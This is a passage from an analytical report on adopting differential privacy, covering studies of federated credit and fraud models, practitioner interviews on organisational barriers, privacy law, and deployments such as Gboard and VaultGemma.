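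The guarantee covers one transaction, so it is much weaker for a customer with many payments. A payment between two participating banks might appear in both banks' records, which would double its ε. The accounting leaves out the averages each bank uses to rescale its data, the same omission Rahman and colleagues found in their own system.

### Credit scoring with two kinds of privacy

In the main credit study, *FSL-BDP*, Amed, Sen and Banerjee (2026) trained models to predict when a borrower will default, since a lender loses more when a borrower stops paying after five months than after 20. They used records of about 1.7 million consumer loans from LendingClub in the US, 750,000 small-business loans backed by the US government (SBA), and 220,000 loans from the European platform Bondora. For federated learning, they divided the loans by US state or by country, so the "institutions" are regional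 parts of one lender or loan programme.

The table compares ordinary differential privacy with Bayesian differential privacy, a weaker guarantee, using the concordance index. This index is roughly the share of pairs of borrowers that the model ranks correctly by risk, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Loans | Training | No privacy | Ordinary DP | Bayesian DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub | Central | 0.674 | 0.610 | 0.562 |
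| LendingClub | Federated | 0.667 | 0.633 | 0.638 |
| Bondora | Central | 0.610 | 0.576 | 0.550 |
| Bondora | Federated | 0.602 | 0.576 | 0.582 |
| SBA | Central | 0.748 | 0.696 | 0.692 |
| SBA | Federated | 0.738 | 0.699 | 0.704 |

In federated training, ordinary differential privacy reduced the models' advantage over guessing by between 16% and 25%. That is a substantial loss for a lender because these models weren't very accurate to begin with.

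The study's main finding is that ordinary differential privacy does better when one organisation holds all the data, while Bayesian differential privacy does better in federated training. Amed and colleagues conclude that a lender should test privacy methods in the system it plans to use. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for the reversal is weak because the federated differences are only 0.005 or 0.006, while the standard deviations across runs range from 0.012 to 0.047.

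The researchers also report that Bayesian differential privacy did better than ordinary differential privacy in 39 of 62 regions, with p = 0.028. That value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would roughly double it. The regions within each dataset share one model, so they are not 62 independent trials. On later Bondora loans, ordinary differential privacy was slightly ahead even in federated training (0.517 to 0.515).

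The training settings may explain part of the pattern. All the models used batches of 32, which is very small for private training on nearly a million LendingClub loans. An organisation with all the data in one place could use much larger batches, so the central results probably understate how well both methods can perform. The researchers set target privacy budgets (ε) of 0.5, 1, 2 and 10, but their results table doesn't give the ε for each score. Their description of the training runs also contradicts the table, because it puts Bayesian differential privacy ahead in central training at strict budgets.

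### What Bayesian differential privacy relaxes

Ordinary differential privacy covers any possible record, so its privacy loss is calculated as if each borrower changed the sum of the gradients by the full clipping bound C. Bayesian differential privacy instead treats borrowers as independent draws from a distribution and limits the privacy loss for records typical of that distribution.

In the version that Amed and colleagues describe, the accountant does the following at each training step:

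1. It replaces one record in the batch with another drawn from the assumed distribution.
2. It measures how far the average clipped gradient moves.
3. It repeats this several times and calculates a privacy cost from the measured distances, with a margin for estimation error.
4. It adds this cost to the running total, which it later converts into an ε.

The privacy loss from a training step grows roughly with the square of the distance that one borrower's data moves the gradient. Suppose typical borrowers move it by a fifth of the maximum. The Bayesian accountant then counts about a twenty-fifth of the worst-case loss, which gives a much smaller ε for the same noise. But a borrower with very unusual finances might move the gradient by the maximum. By the Gaussian accountant's formula, if ε is 1 for typical borrowers, it is about 6 for this one.

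The people who stand out most therefore get the weakest protection. The independence assumption can also fail, for example when a married couple, or a company and its owner, borrow from the same lender. Amed and colleagues state that the two guarantees are not equivalent, so a bank comparing products should not treat a Bayesian ε of 1 as equal to an ordinary ε of 1. A fair test of accuracy would have to give both methods the same worst-case protection.

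### The cost of keeping a model up to date

Credit models go out of date. Without differential privacy, the federated Bondora model scored 0.602 on loans from its training period and 0.529 on later ones, which is close to guessing. The SBA model fell from 0.738 to 0.631. Amed and colleagues describe regular retraining as standard practice, but say it becomes difficult when a privacy budget limits how often a lender can update the model.

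Each retraining on the same records adds to a customer's total ε. At ε = 1 per update, the Gaussian accountant gives a total of about 4 after a year of monthly updates and nearly 10 after a year of weekly ones. If a bank trains each update only on new transactions, ε for any single transaction stays at 1, but the total for a customer who keeps making payments still grows. To limit each customer's total, the bank has to update less often, add more noise each time, or leave some customers' data out of some updates.

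### Explanations can leak too

Banks often explain a decision with SHAP values, which estimate how much each input, such as the amount or the age of the account, raised or lowered a score. If the model was trained with differential privacy, these explanations are post-processing and use no extra privacy budget, as long as they depend only on the model and the case being explained. Some versions of SHAP also compare the case with baseline records. Roth and colleagues used 500 baseline samples, which was harmless because their data was artificial. A bank that took its baseline from real customers would be using their records without counting that use against the privacy budget.

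Many banks use boosted decision trees to detect fraud, but DP-SGD is not designed for them. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (Gul and Homayounvala, 2026) left such a model unchanged and added noise only to its SHAP values. It used a balanced sample of 10,000 drawn from 590,540 real card transactions from a public competition. An attack that used the explanations to guess whether a transaction was in the training data was right 61.7% of the time for a centrally trained model, 51.6% for a federated one and 49.8% after noise was added. With 1,200 test cases, the difference between the last two could easily be chance. Adding noise to the trees themselves made the model no better than guessing at detecting fraud.

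The study's stated guarantee of ε = 1.2 covers only the explanations, not the model or its predictions. The figure also appears to be wrong. The researchers limited the Euclidean length of each list of 40 SHAP values to 0.8, then added Laplace noise, which must be scaled to the largest possible sum of the absolute differences between two lists. That sum can reach about 10, so the noise they used gives an ε of about 15 for a single explanation, and each further explanation adds to it.

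### Money laundering without a stated budget

*DPxFin* (Kanagavelu, Nepal and colleagues, 2026) describes a federated system for detecting money laundering. The system compares each bank's update with the average and adds less noise for the banks whose updates are closest to it, in some cases a fifth as much. This raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points over fixed noise, to between 89% and 91%, compared with 92% to 94% without privacy. The paper reports a starting noise multiplier of σ = 1 but no ε or δ, so it is hard to judge how strong the privacy protection is.

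This gain comes with weaker privacy for the favoured banks' customers. Consider an attacker who sees one noisy update and tries to tell whether it includes a payment whose gradient has the maximum length. The attacker's largest possible advantage is 0.38 at σ = 1, but 0.99 at σ = 0.2, where the noise barely hides whether the payment is included. The accuracy of one reconstruction attack did fall from 92.9% to 58.5%, but that result does not guarantee protection against other attacks.

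The data cause further problems. IBM's original synthetic dataset has about 5 million transactions, 5,000 of them laundering. The researchers blended existing laundering records to create about 2.5 million additional ones, or about 500 for every original. With real customers, one person's transaction would influence hundreds of training records, so a privacy guarantee for a single training record would not cover that person.

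They also tested the model on the enlarged dataset, where about a third of the records were laundering. Suppose a model catches 90% of laundering and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate transactions. About 90% of its alerts would be correct in the enlarged data, but fewer than 2% would be correct at the original laundering rate of 1 in 1,000. A bank therefore can't use accuracy on rebalanced data to estimate how many alerts its investigators will have to check.

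### What banks have tried

Banks have tested several privacy-enhancing technologies together, though mostly on artificial data. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran trials with 13 banks and ten million artificial transactions. The shared model was twice as effective at finding known fraud as a model trained on one bank's data. *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (Dave and Santhanagopalan, 2024) describes the design as federated learning with trusted execution environments and secure aggregation, but does not mention differential privacy. Swift plans a second phase with real transactions.

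The NVIDIA study included differential privacy, but the paper describes all the data as synthetic. J.P. Morgan's statement that each institution trained a model "on its own data" could be mistaken to mean that the study used customers' data. Two of the banks had already worked together on Project AIKYA, which BNY's *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Financial Transactions through Decentralized AI* presents as a proof of concept for federated learning. *FedSyn* (2025) describes a research framework from J.P. Morgan staff that combines federated learning with differential privacy to generate synthetic training data.

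The Frankfurt company Spotixx and the Dutch company Roseman Labs are extending a platform that lets banks analyse suspicious patterns together. The platform uses secure multiparty computation, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Eurostars-Förderung* (2026), and the publicly funded project was due to run for two years from October 2026. Five banks in Singapore have begun pooling transaction data so that AI can find scams that a single bank would miss, according to PYMNTS's *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026). It is unclear which privacy technology, if any, protects the pooled data.

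Some of these projects may use differential privacy that their announcements don't mention. But banks have a good reason to prefer encryption in much of this work. Both Swift's trials and the German platform aim to identify particular suspicious accounts, and differential privacy limits how much a result can depend on one person's data. Suppose a bank asks whether any other bank has flagged an account. At ε = 1, a differentially private system that is equally reliable for flagged and unflagged accounts can answer correctly at most 73% of the time. Encryption can give the exact answer while hiding the other banks' records.

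Differential privacy suits the shared model better, because a fraud model should learn patterns that many customers have in common. The safeguards in Swift's design cover only the training, so a bank that joined the second phase of the trials would have to decide whether the finished model needs its own privacy guarantee. The bank can't determine from existing studies how much accuracy it would lose by adding one, because the NVIDIA results come from artificial fraud and the credit results come from real loans to a different kind of customer. It would have to measure the loss on its own transactions, keeping the proportion of fraud the same as in practice.

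## How companies and their legal duties shape adoption

Before a bank can measure how much differential privacy (DP) would degrade results on its own transaction data, one person there has to propose the test and another has to agree to fund it. Four small studies of people who handle sensitive data help explain why this seldom happens. Three concern DP, and one covers privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) in general. None examined fine-tuning a language model.

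### What practitioners told researchers

For *Lessons Learned*, Garrido, Liu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 24 practitioners at nine companies, five in the EU and four in the US. None of the companies had deployed DP. Nineteen of the practitioners were data analysts or engineers. The other five were data stewards, who decide whether an analyst may see a dataset, and all five worked for the same corporation.

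At the large companies, analysts asked for a new dataset once or twice a month on average and usually waited one or two weeks for it. A first request for data in another country could take nine months. Analysts at the stewards' corporation requested 5,073 datasets in 2021. Once analysts had access, little except company policy prevented misuse. The companies removed names, rounded locations and dropped unusual records, but they could not measure how much privacy this provided.

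Most of the analysts liked the idea of noisy queries that would let them explore a dataset without waiting for permission. They were warier of noise in their final results. On average they wanted about 98% accuracy, and nobody would accept less than 95%. One explained that in this job "you are not allowed to be wrong". Garrido and colleagues suggest that companies would have to change how they award bonuses to allow for errors caused by the noise.

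Whether DP can reach 98% accuracy depends mostly on how many people a statistic covers. With the standard noise for a count at ε = 1, a count of 1,000 customers will almost always be within 2% of the truth, but a count of 50 will be off by more than 2% in 37% of cases. Reaching 98% is harder for trained models, and many of the private medical and financial models lost more than 2% of their accuracy. The interviews provide little evidence about such models because only six of the analysts used machine learning.

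In *Don't Look at the Data!*, Sarathy, Song and colleagues (2023) watched 19 people who were not experts in DP use it to release or explore statistics about a sensitive dataset. Nine were social science researchers and ten worked for research data archives. They used DP Creator, a prototype that some of the study's researchers had helped design.

The participants understood that spending more of the privacy budget on a statistic makes it more accurate, but other settings confused them. The tool needs a plausible range for each variable, and one participant entered a wide range for income, believing this would hide sensitive values. A wider range adds noise but leaves ε unchanged, so it only made the result worse. Another participant, who could not see the raw data, didn't know whether a variable ran from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and got a histogram that was impossible to interpret. With real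 data, a second attempt would have used more of the budget.

Several participants feared being blamed if a wrong choice exposed someone's data. One archivist wanted lawyers to check the tool before any researcher used it. All 19 participants asked for expert guidance at some point, even though the tool could choose ε for them using preset values matched to a university's data security levels. For example, the preset for data that could cause material harm if disclosed was ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001. Their requests for guidance despite these presets support Cyffers's view that choosing ε is only part of the difficulty.

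People who have completed a deployment also think expertise matters. For *Illuminating the Landscape of Differential Privacy*, Panavas, Sarker and colleagues interviewed 18 US practitioners who had worked on real deployments, then checked the resulting account with five more. The 18 were seven DP experts, five data custodians, three managers and three specialists in the subject of the data. Panavas and colleagues conclude that a DP expert is crucial even when free software is available, because a mistake could damage an organisation's reputation or cause legal trouble. The study included no deployments without an expert for comparison, and it focused mainly on how charts help people communicate.

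For *Adopt a PET!*, a Canadian study of privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) in general, Shafieinejad, He and Kacsmar (2026) put six open questions to people in industry and received 22 anonymous sets of answers between May 2024 and January 2025. Most of the companies on their main mailing list were in information technology, and the next most common sectors were health and finance. Asked to name a widely adopted privacy technology, respondents gave encryption, access control, password managers and anonymisation. Some gave answers that researchers would not call PETs, such as antivirus software.

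None of the 22 mentioned DP, but some may have known about it. They were asked what was already in wide use, so anyone who knew about DP would have had good reason to leave it out.

### Following a decision through a company

According to the Canadian respondents, a company usually starts looking for new privacy technology when IT staff, a security team or a subject specialist points out a need. They may be responding to a new law, a client's request or a known weakness. Few of them are likely to know that a model can reveal its training records. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on its admission notes and wanted to offer it to outside clinics, its security team could find that the notes were encrypted and the server was secure, and conclude that nothing needed fixing.

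A company without a specialist can therefore fail to consider differential privacy at all, and it will not count this as a rejection. Garrido and colleagues saw something similar among the stewards, who worried mostly about unauthorised use and leaks of raw data. The stewards' corporation paid much less attention to what its analysts' results might reveal.

If somebody at the hospital does raise the problem, the hospital then has to compare solutions. Canadian companies ask their existing suppliers, consultants and lawyers, and look at what competitors do. Some rely on a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft for most of their compliance. Such a supplier can easily recommend a product that controls access to the model without limiting what the model reveals. The hospital needs someone who can tell access control from limits on what the model reveals, and work out how many patients the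 hospital has, which notes belong to which patient and how much accuracy it can give up.

In the approval process that Shafieinejad and colleagues describe, IT, security, compliance and user representatives agree on a solution, the company tests it, and executives give final approval. A small company may skip most of these steps. One respondent's company had no formal process and left privacy to individual teams, while another respondent said that being small made changes quick.

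DP makes approval harder because managers have to accept a risk they may not understand. In the interviews by Panavas and colleagues, one subject specialist called policy people "the least equipped to actually make decisions", although they are the ones who make them. If nobody can explain to a hospital's executives what ε = 4 would allow an attacker to learn and why DP made the model worse, their safest choice is to refuse.

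A refusal can also come late. Panavas and colleagues describe a verification stage in which subject specialists check whether they can still do their work with the noisy data. If they can't, the DP expert adjusts the settings and the specialists check again. At the hospital, doctors would probably be the ones to notice that a private model misses too many diagnoses. A team without an expert might assume that privacy makes these errors unavoidable and give up, when the real cause was a poor learning rate.

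### Expertise compared with cost, customers and slow access

The Canadian respondents listed price, ease of use, accuracy and compatibility with their existing systems as factors that would make a privacy technology easier to adopt. They rarely mentioned a lack of specialists. But for DP, these obstacles are hard to separate from expertise. The software is often free, so much of the cost is the time of people who know how to use it. Integration also takes skill, since someone has to change the training code and link every record to the right patient.

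Weak customer demand is more clearly a separate obstacle. One respondent said their company has more reason to adopt a privacy measure if clients want it or if it is becoming standard in the industry. Another had to explain to customers why their company used technologies that big corporations had not fully adopted. A small company that tries DP first therefore has to persuade its customers as well as pay for the work. Shafieinejad and colleagues found that smaller companies often copy larger ones because they assume a large company has more to lose and will have chosen well.

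The best-known large users of DP, such as Apple, Google and the US Census Bureau, have mostly used it to collect or publish statistics. A hospital's executives may see the method as respectable because of these examples, but its engineers will find little help in them with choosing clipping bounds or batch sizes, since following them closely would produce noisy patient statistics instead of a trained model.

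Slow data access is the strongest business reason for DP in the interviews by Garrido and colleagues. If analysts could explore data through noisy queries, they would waste less time waiting for datasets that turn out to be useless. But somebody would have to ration the queries, because each one adds to the privacy loss. The analysts ran about 50 queries a week on average, and about 30% of these were totals, averages and similar summaries. If an analyst ran 15 such queries a week on the same customers at ε = 0.1 each, the total ε by simple addition would be 1.5 after one week and 78 after a year.

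This benefit does not extend to fine-tuning, because whoever runs DP-SGD needs the original notes, and an analyst would still have to wait for them. The stewards could in principle run the training themselves and hand over only the finished model. Garrido and colleagues asked all five stewards whether they could run an analyst's program this way. Most thought this would be a sensible future step, but none had the technical training and their systems did not support it.

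None of the four studies counted how many projects failed for each reason, so they can't establish which obstacle is the largest. They suggest that most companies never get far enough to need a DP expert, because nobody notices the problem or no customer asks for a solution. Among companies that do try, success depends on expertise, and experience with DP Creator suggests a simpler interface will not fully replace it.

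### The case that DP will stay rare

Schneider, Bailie and Iacobucci (2025), in *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off*, doubt that better software would do much for adoption. They argue that companies want to buy anonymisation and switch it on, as they do with encryption, but that it will never work that way. A retailer that shares sales data has to choose the dataset, the unit to protect (each transaction, customer or store), the variables to cover, the mathematical standard and how strictly to apply it. By varying such choices, researchers have created more than 200 versions of DP. A solution for one company rarely suits another, and business partners that choose differently may struggle to exchange data.

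Their main example is the 2020 US census, where a large team of experts needed more than five years to apply differential privacy to a dataset with seven questions. They also cite OpenDP, a free software project supported by several large institutions, which had no stable release after five years.

According to Schneider and colleagues, most companies still analyse real customer records inside secure cloud systems. They can combine this with access controls, deletion schedules, checks on users and data agreements, which are cheaper and easier to use in many projects at once. Schneider and colleagues expect DP to work only where the insight a company wants is much broader than the unit DP protects, such as disease rates across a large city. They add that companies often adopt anonymisation more for their brand than for their customers.

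The point about custom work fits the evidence from HIV-PrivFed, where noise settings that would suit a large hospital gave almost no formal protection in Bucharest. The census is a less fair comparison, because a hospital would use an existing training method and release one model, while the Census Bureau had to publish consistent figures for areas as small as a city block. A company that avoids DP still makes these choices. If it deletes names from a file, it has also chosen what to protect and which variables to cover, perhaps without noticing.

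The cheaper measures, such as access controls, also do not limit what a model reveals to its authorised users. They might reasonably be enough for a hospital that keeps its model for a few trusted staff, but a company that sells a model to hundreds of clinics could not rely on them in the same way.

Schneider and colleagues write that companies probably can't have both consumer-level insights and consumer-level anonymisation. This is a good reason not to expect a useful anonymous list of individual customers, but it doesn't rule out a private credit model, which can still score applicants from their own details.

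### What the law requires

*Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes the purpose of removing identities from data as legal rather than technical. Laws regulate data that identify a person but not most other data, so a company avoids many duties if it can show that its data identify nobody. The US and Europe have different requirements for showing this.

The US health privacy law, HIPAA, allows two ways to de-identify health data. Under Safe Harbor, a hospital must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and dates more exact than a year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that the risk of identification is very small and document the reasons. The US health department's guidance gives no number for "very small" and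 requires no particular method or degree. An expert may use DP as part of the argument, but HIPAA doesn't require DP or set a value for ε.

Both routes suit a file of records better than a trained model. A hospital could remove the 18 identifiers from its notes and fine-tune a model on the rest without adding noise, but the Yale experiment suggests that sensitive details would remain.

A hospital may not have to de-identify its patient records. HIPAA lets it use identifiable records for treatment and much of its own administration, and share them with a contractor that signs a business associate agreement. If a model that sorts clinical notes falls within these uses, differential privacy is voluntary.

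The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information. To decide whether data are anonymous, a company must consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, taking into account cost, time and available technology. The GDPR requires suitable safeguards for personal data. It lists encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) as examples but does not mention differential privacy.

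The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, applied this test to AI models in a December 2024 opinion. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The developer has to show that the likelihood of extracting training data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries even by accident, is insignificant. Regulators can consider how the developer selected the data, whether it used techniques such as DP, how well the model withstood attacks and how well the developer documented all this. DP counts in the developer's favour, but the opinion does not require it or name an acceptable ε.

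A hospital may still use a model that fails the anonymity test, but the GDPR applies to the model, so the hospital needs a legal basis for using it and must respect patients' rights over their data. The GDPR also covers training, even if the resulting model is anonymous, because the hospital uses identifiable notes to train it.

These rules may soon become clearer, because the EDPB has drafted *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which were open for public comment until 30 October 2026. As Chatzitheodorou explains in *It's all 'relative'*, the draft allows the same data to be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify people. If regulators apply this to models, a clinic that can only use the model through a chat window might hold no personal data, while the hospital that has the notes and the model's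 parameters still does. The hospital could then get some of the legal benefit by limiting access instead of adding noise.

A recent case involving Google also shows how contracts can take the place of technical protection. The European Commission was deciding how Google's parent company, Alphabet, must share search data with rival search engines. Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* that the European Data Protection Board accepted anonymisation backed by contracts, although it considered the click data highly unique. In comments sent with a covering letter in May 2026, the board warned that the measures might not be sufficient for anonymisation where the legal or practical circumstances differ (Talus, 2026).

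The UK applies a similar test for anonymous data. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published guidance on PETs in 2023 and encouraged organisations that share large amounts of personal data to consider using them within five years. Under the guidance, DP can produce anonymous results if there is enough noise, but how much is enough has to be worked out case by case. Schneider and colleagues cite the regulator as cautious about relying on DP for compliance.

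Financial rules are more specific about securing data than about limiting what a model reveals. The US Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, which covers lenders and other financial companies that are not banks, requires companies to encrypt customer information and use multi-factor authentication. It does not require DP.

| Rule or guidance | What an organisation has to show or do | Position on DP |
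|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, Safe Harbor | Remove 18 kinds of identifier and have no actual knowledge that the rest identifies anyone | Not mentioned |
| HIPAA, Expert Determination | Get an expert's finding that the risk is very small | Optional, no ε |
| GDPR | Show that no reasonably likely means would identify a person | Not mentioned |
| EDPB opinion on AI models | Show that the likelihood of getting training data out is insignificant | One example of useful evidence, no ε |
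| UK guidance on PETs | Consider whether a PET would help | One option, no ε |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | Encrypt customer information and use multi-factor authentication | Not mentioned |

### How the rules affect the incentive to pay for expertise

A hospital that pays for DP can better justify its privacy claim but gains little legal certainty. It might hire a specialist, train a model at ε = 2 for each patient and accept lower accuracy, but no US or European regulator has promised to treat that model as anonymous. A competitor that removes the 18 identifiers from its notes can show that it followed a rule, even if its model leaks more.

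Expert Determination gives US hospitals a reason to pay for expertise, but not necessarily in DP. A statistician who usually assesses tables of patient records could be well qualified under HIPAA without any experience of DP-SGD. The EU's approach to models creates a stronger incentive, at least for a company that wants to claim its model is anonymous. Such a company needs someone to run attacks on the model, interpret the results and explain to a regulator why the results are convincing. DP could make that explanation easier, because it also covers attacks that nobody has tried.

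Liability may push people in the other direction. Deleting names is a familiar practice, but a data manager who sets up DP has to make unfamiliar choices, and any mistake could be traced back to them. Several participants in the study by Sarathy and colleagues described this fear. The researchers suggest that trained privacy officers or research ethics boards could take over decisions about the privacy budget, but they acknowledge that the training would take considerable resources and that the connection between DP and privacy law is still unclear.

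A law that specified an ε would make DP easier to buy, since a hospital could write the number into a contract and check offers against it. But a supplier could comply only nominally, by protecting single notes instead of patients or by reporting the ε it aimed for instead of the one it achieved. To be effective, the law would also have to specify δ, the unit of privacy and the accounting method, and someone would have to check them. It might therefore increase demand for specialists, whereas a hospital can follow Safe Harbor without one.

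### Why concern about privacy does not lead banks to DP

Financial firms and regulators cited data privacy and protection more often than any other AI risk in the survey behind the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The survey covered 628 financial firms, AI vendors and regulators in 151 jurisdictions, and 74% of firms and 80% of regulators named this risk. Among vendors it came second, at 65%, just behind unreliable outputs.

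This category is much broader than leaks from training data. It could include staff pasting customers' details into a chatbot, or a supplier storing them in the wrong country. Since 63% of the firms use internal systems built on outside companies' AI models, many may be thinking mainly about the data they send to those companies, which DP in fine-tuning would not protect.

In the survey, 79% of regulators said that being able to explain AI models was important or critical to their objectives, but only half of the firms used methods for doing so, even though free tools such as SHAP are widely available and don't change a model's accuracy. DP usually reduces accuracy, so firms have even less reason to adopt it than explainability tools, unless a regulator or customer insists.

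Many firms also have little money for differential privacy. In the Cambridge survey, 53% spent less than $100,000 a year on AI, and a full-time privacy specialist could cost more than that in a high-wage country. These firms would need to share a specialist or buy a finished product. Buying a product might not transfer the responsibility. When AI causes harm, 38% of regulators would hold the regulated firm primarily responsible, compared with 18% of firms and 16% of vendors.

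Suppliers may also steer firms towards technologies other than DP. In February 2026, the banking trade body UK Finance published an opinion piece urging firms to use PETs with AI. The piece recommends computing on encrypted data and using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact without revealing the data behind it, but does not mention DP. Its author runs Optalysys, which develops hardware for encrypted computing.

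### What governments could do

The OECD's *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025) proposes that governments encourage privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) through guidance, regulatory sandboxes and support for research and development, with the aim of building a lasting market for them. The OECD includes differential privacy among the tools for creating and sharing AI models confidentially, but warns that combining PETs still requires difficult trade-offs between usefulness, efficiency and ease of use.

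Guidance would help most early in the decision, when a company has to notice that its model might leak, but it would have to reach people who don't read official documents. Shafieinejad and colleagues cite a survey in which only one in four Canadian businesses had used the federal privacy commissioner's information and tools. Several of their own respondents relied on newsletters or consultants instead, and one complained that government information was too advanced for the staff who had to apply it. The researchers recommend reaching companies through these newsletters and consultants, and suggest that research institutes could certify privacy technology. A certificate could reassure a hospital's executives, but the institute would still have to examine how the hospital groups its notes and retrains its model.

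Research funding could reduce the loss of accuracy, which matters to the analysts who wanted 98%, but it would do less for a company whose customers have never asked for differential privacy.

A regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision, addresses the legal uncertainty more directly. A hospital could bring a model with a stated ε, δ and unit of privacy, along with the results of attacks on it, and ask whether the regulator considers the model anonymous. The first test would still need a specialist, but if the regulator published its reasons, the next hospital would have a worked example to follow and a better idea of what it would get for its spending.

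## Whether private fine-tuning is used, and what is used instead

The best-documented examples of private fine-tuning come from phone keyboards. Gboard, Google's keyboard app, uses small language models to suggest the next word. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes more than 30 of these models that Google trained with differential privacy (DP) and launched in at least 15 countries. Xu and Zhang believed this was the largest deployment of user-level DP, which protects all of a person's data together.

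### Keyboards, email replies and VaultGemma

Google trains each Gboard model on public web text first and then on what people type, so the private stage is a form of fine-tuning. The typed text stays on the phone, which sends only a model update. Google limits the size of each update and adds noise. The models' ε values ranged from 0.994 to 13.69, with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. In user tests, the private models either matched earlier language models without DP or clearly beat the simpler, non-neural models they replaced.

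Google needed at least 12 million phones to reach the lowest ε, which was for Brazilian Portuguese. More than 12,000 phones contributed to each of 2,000 training rounds, and no phone could contribute more than twice. Spain has fewer users, and its first private model had an ε of 8.9. Better practice lowered this to 5.37, and a new algorithm then lowered it to 3.42 without adding phones to each round. The engineers used simulations on public data to look for good noise settings, which avoids the privacy loss from tuning on private records. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every Gboard language model in production that had learned from user data had a DP guarantee.

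Even here, sources describe the unit of privacy differently. Google calls the guarantee user-level, but *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025), a review of 42 sources on commercial and government deployments, lists the unit for the US English model as one device per 24 hours. The two guarantees differ for anyone whose phone contributes on several days.

Microsoft used DP to train a model that suggests replies to emails and chat messages in its Office tools. The guarantee is ε = 4 for each user's data over six months, the maximum Microsoft's internal policy allows. In experiments, its researchers used ε = 3 as their main setting. Because ε is an exponent, going from 3 to 4 raises the largest factor by which one user's data can change the probability of an output from about 20 to about 55. Khavkin and Toch call the change a 33% loss of privacy, which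 understates it.

A system that uses DP doesn't always have a strong privacy guarantee. Desfontaines's list of deployments includes a Google text-selection model for Android phones. Its reported ε is "in the hundreds", which provides practically no privacy guarantee in the worst case.

In September 2025 Google also released VaultGemma, a general-purpose language model with 1 billion parameters that anyone can download. Google trained the model with DP throughout, not only in a final stage. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) and compares the model with two trained without DP.

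| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 1 billion, no privacy | GPT-2, 1.5 billion, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The VaultGemma report concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older training recipe rather than from privacy.

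Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page presents the model as a base for custom models that are "private by design", which a hospital could easily misread. The published ε covers Google's training data, so if the hospital fine-tunes VaultGemma on its own notes without adding noise, its patients have no guarantee. If it instead privately fine-tunes an ordinary model, it protects its patients, but not the people whose details the model had already memorised from the web.

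VaultGemma also shows that the protection DP gives depends on the unit of privacy. Google tested about a million passages from the training data and found none that the model had memorised. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead tested 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 exactly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 10.9% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained without DP. With five attempts per passage, the figures rose to 9.8% and 13.6%.

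The two results are compatible because the guarantee covers a single sequence. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the privacy accounting treats each copy as separate. By simple addition, seven copies have a total ε of 14. Diwan and colleagues could not inspect VaultGemma's training data, so they don't know how often each passage appeared in it. In a hospital, if doctors paste the same paragraph about a patient into 20 notes, a guarantee that covers each note separately does little to stop the model from learning that paragraph.

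### Hospitals, banks and insurers

Neither Khavkin and Toch's review nor Desfontaines's list includes a model that a hospital, bank or insurer trained with DP and put into service. Khavkin and Toch write that healthcare has adopted DP more slowly than other fields, and their health examples are statistics, such as Apple's counts of which types of health data people track. Both sources depend on what organisations publish, though, and a hospital that trains a model for its own staff has little reason to publish the model's ε.

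Research on federated learning gives a rough idea of how rarely such projects are used in practice. Rahman and colleagues cite a review by Teo and colleagues of 612 healthcare studies, of which 5.2%, or about 32, involved real-life use. This percentage doesn't measure the use of DP, which federated learning doesn't require. It is also a share of papers instead of hospitals, so it leaves out unpublished systems, and it may not reflect how hospitals use AI now.

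A team with a good programmer can get software for private fine-tuning for free. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* introduces an open-source library with working examples that fine-tune Google's Gemma models in a few lines of code. In the library's notebook for Gemma 3, the user can switch DP on or off and set ε, δ and the clipping bound. According to a comment in the notebook, changing the number format to save memory may require adjusting the other settings.

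Many organisations would probably prefer to use a cloud provider's fine-tuning service. Neither the review nor the list covers the main commercial services, so it is unclear whether they offered DP in 2026. A hospital considering such a service would need to ask whether it offers DP, what it counts as one record and whether it reports the ε achieved.

### What organisations do instead, and what still leaks

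The most familiar alternative is to remove names and other identifiers before training. The Yale experiment showed that detection software misses some identifiers and leaves other sensitive details in the notes, but it didn't measure how much a model trained on the cleaned notes would leak.

A hospital can also avoid training on patients' records by using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up the relevant records when someone asks a question and passes them to the model. The model's parameters then contain nothing about the hospital's patients, and the hospital can delete a record or restrict who may look it up. But the answer may still reveal more of the record than the person asking should see.

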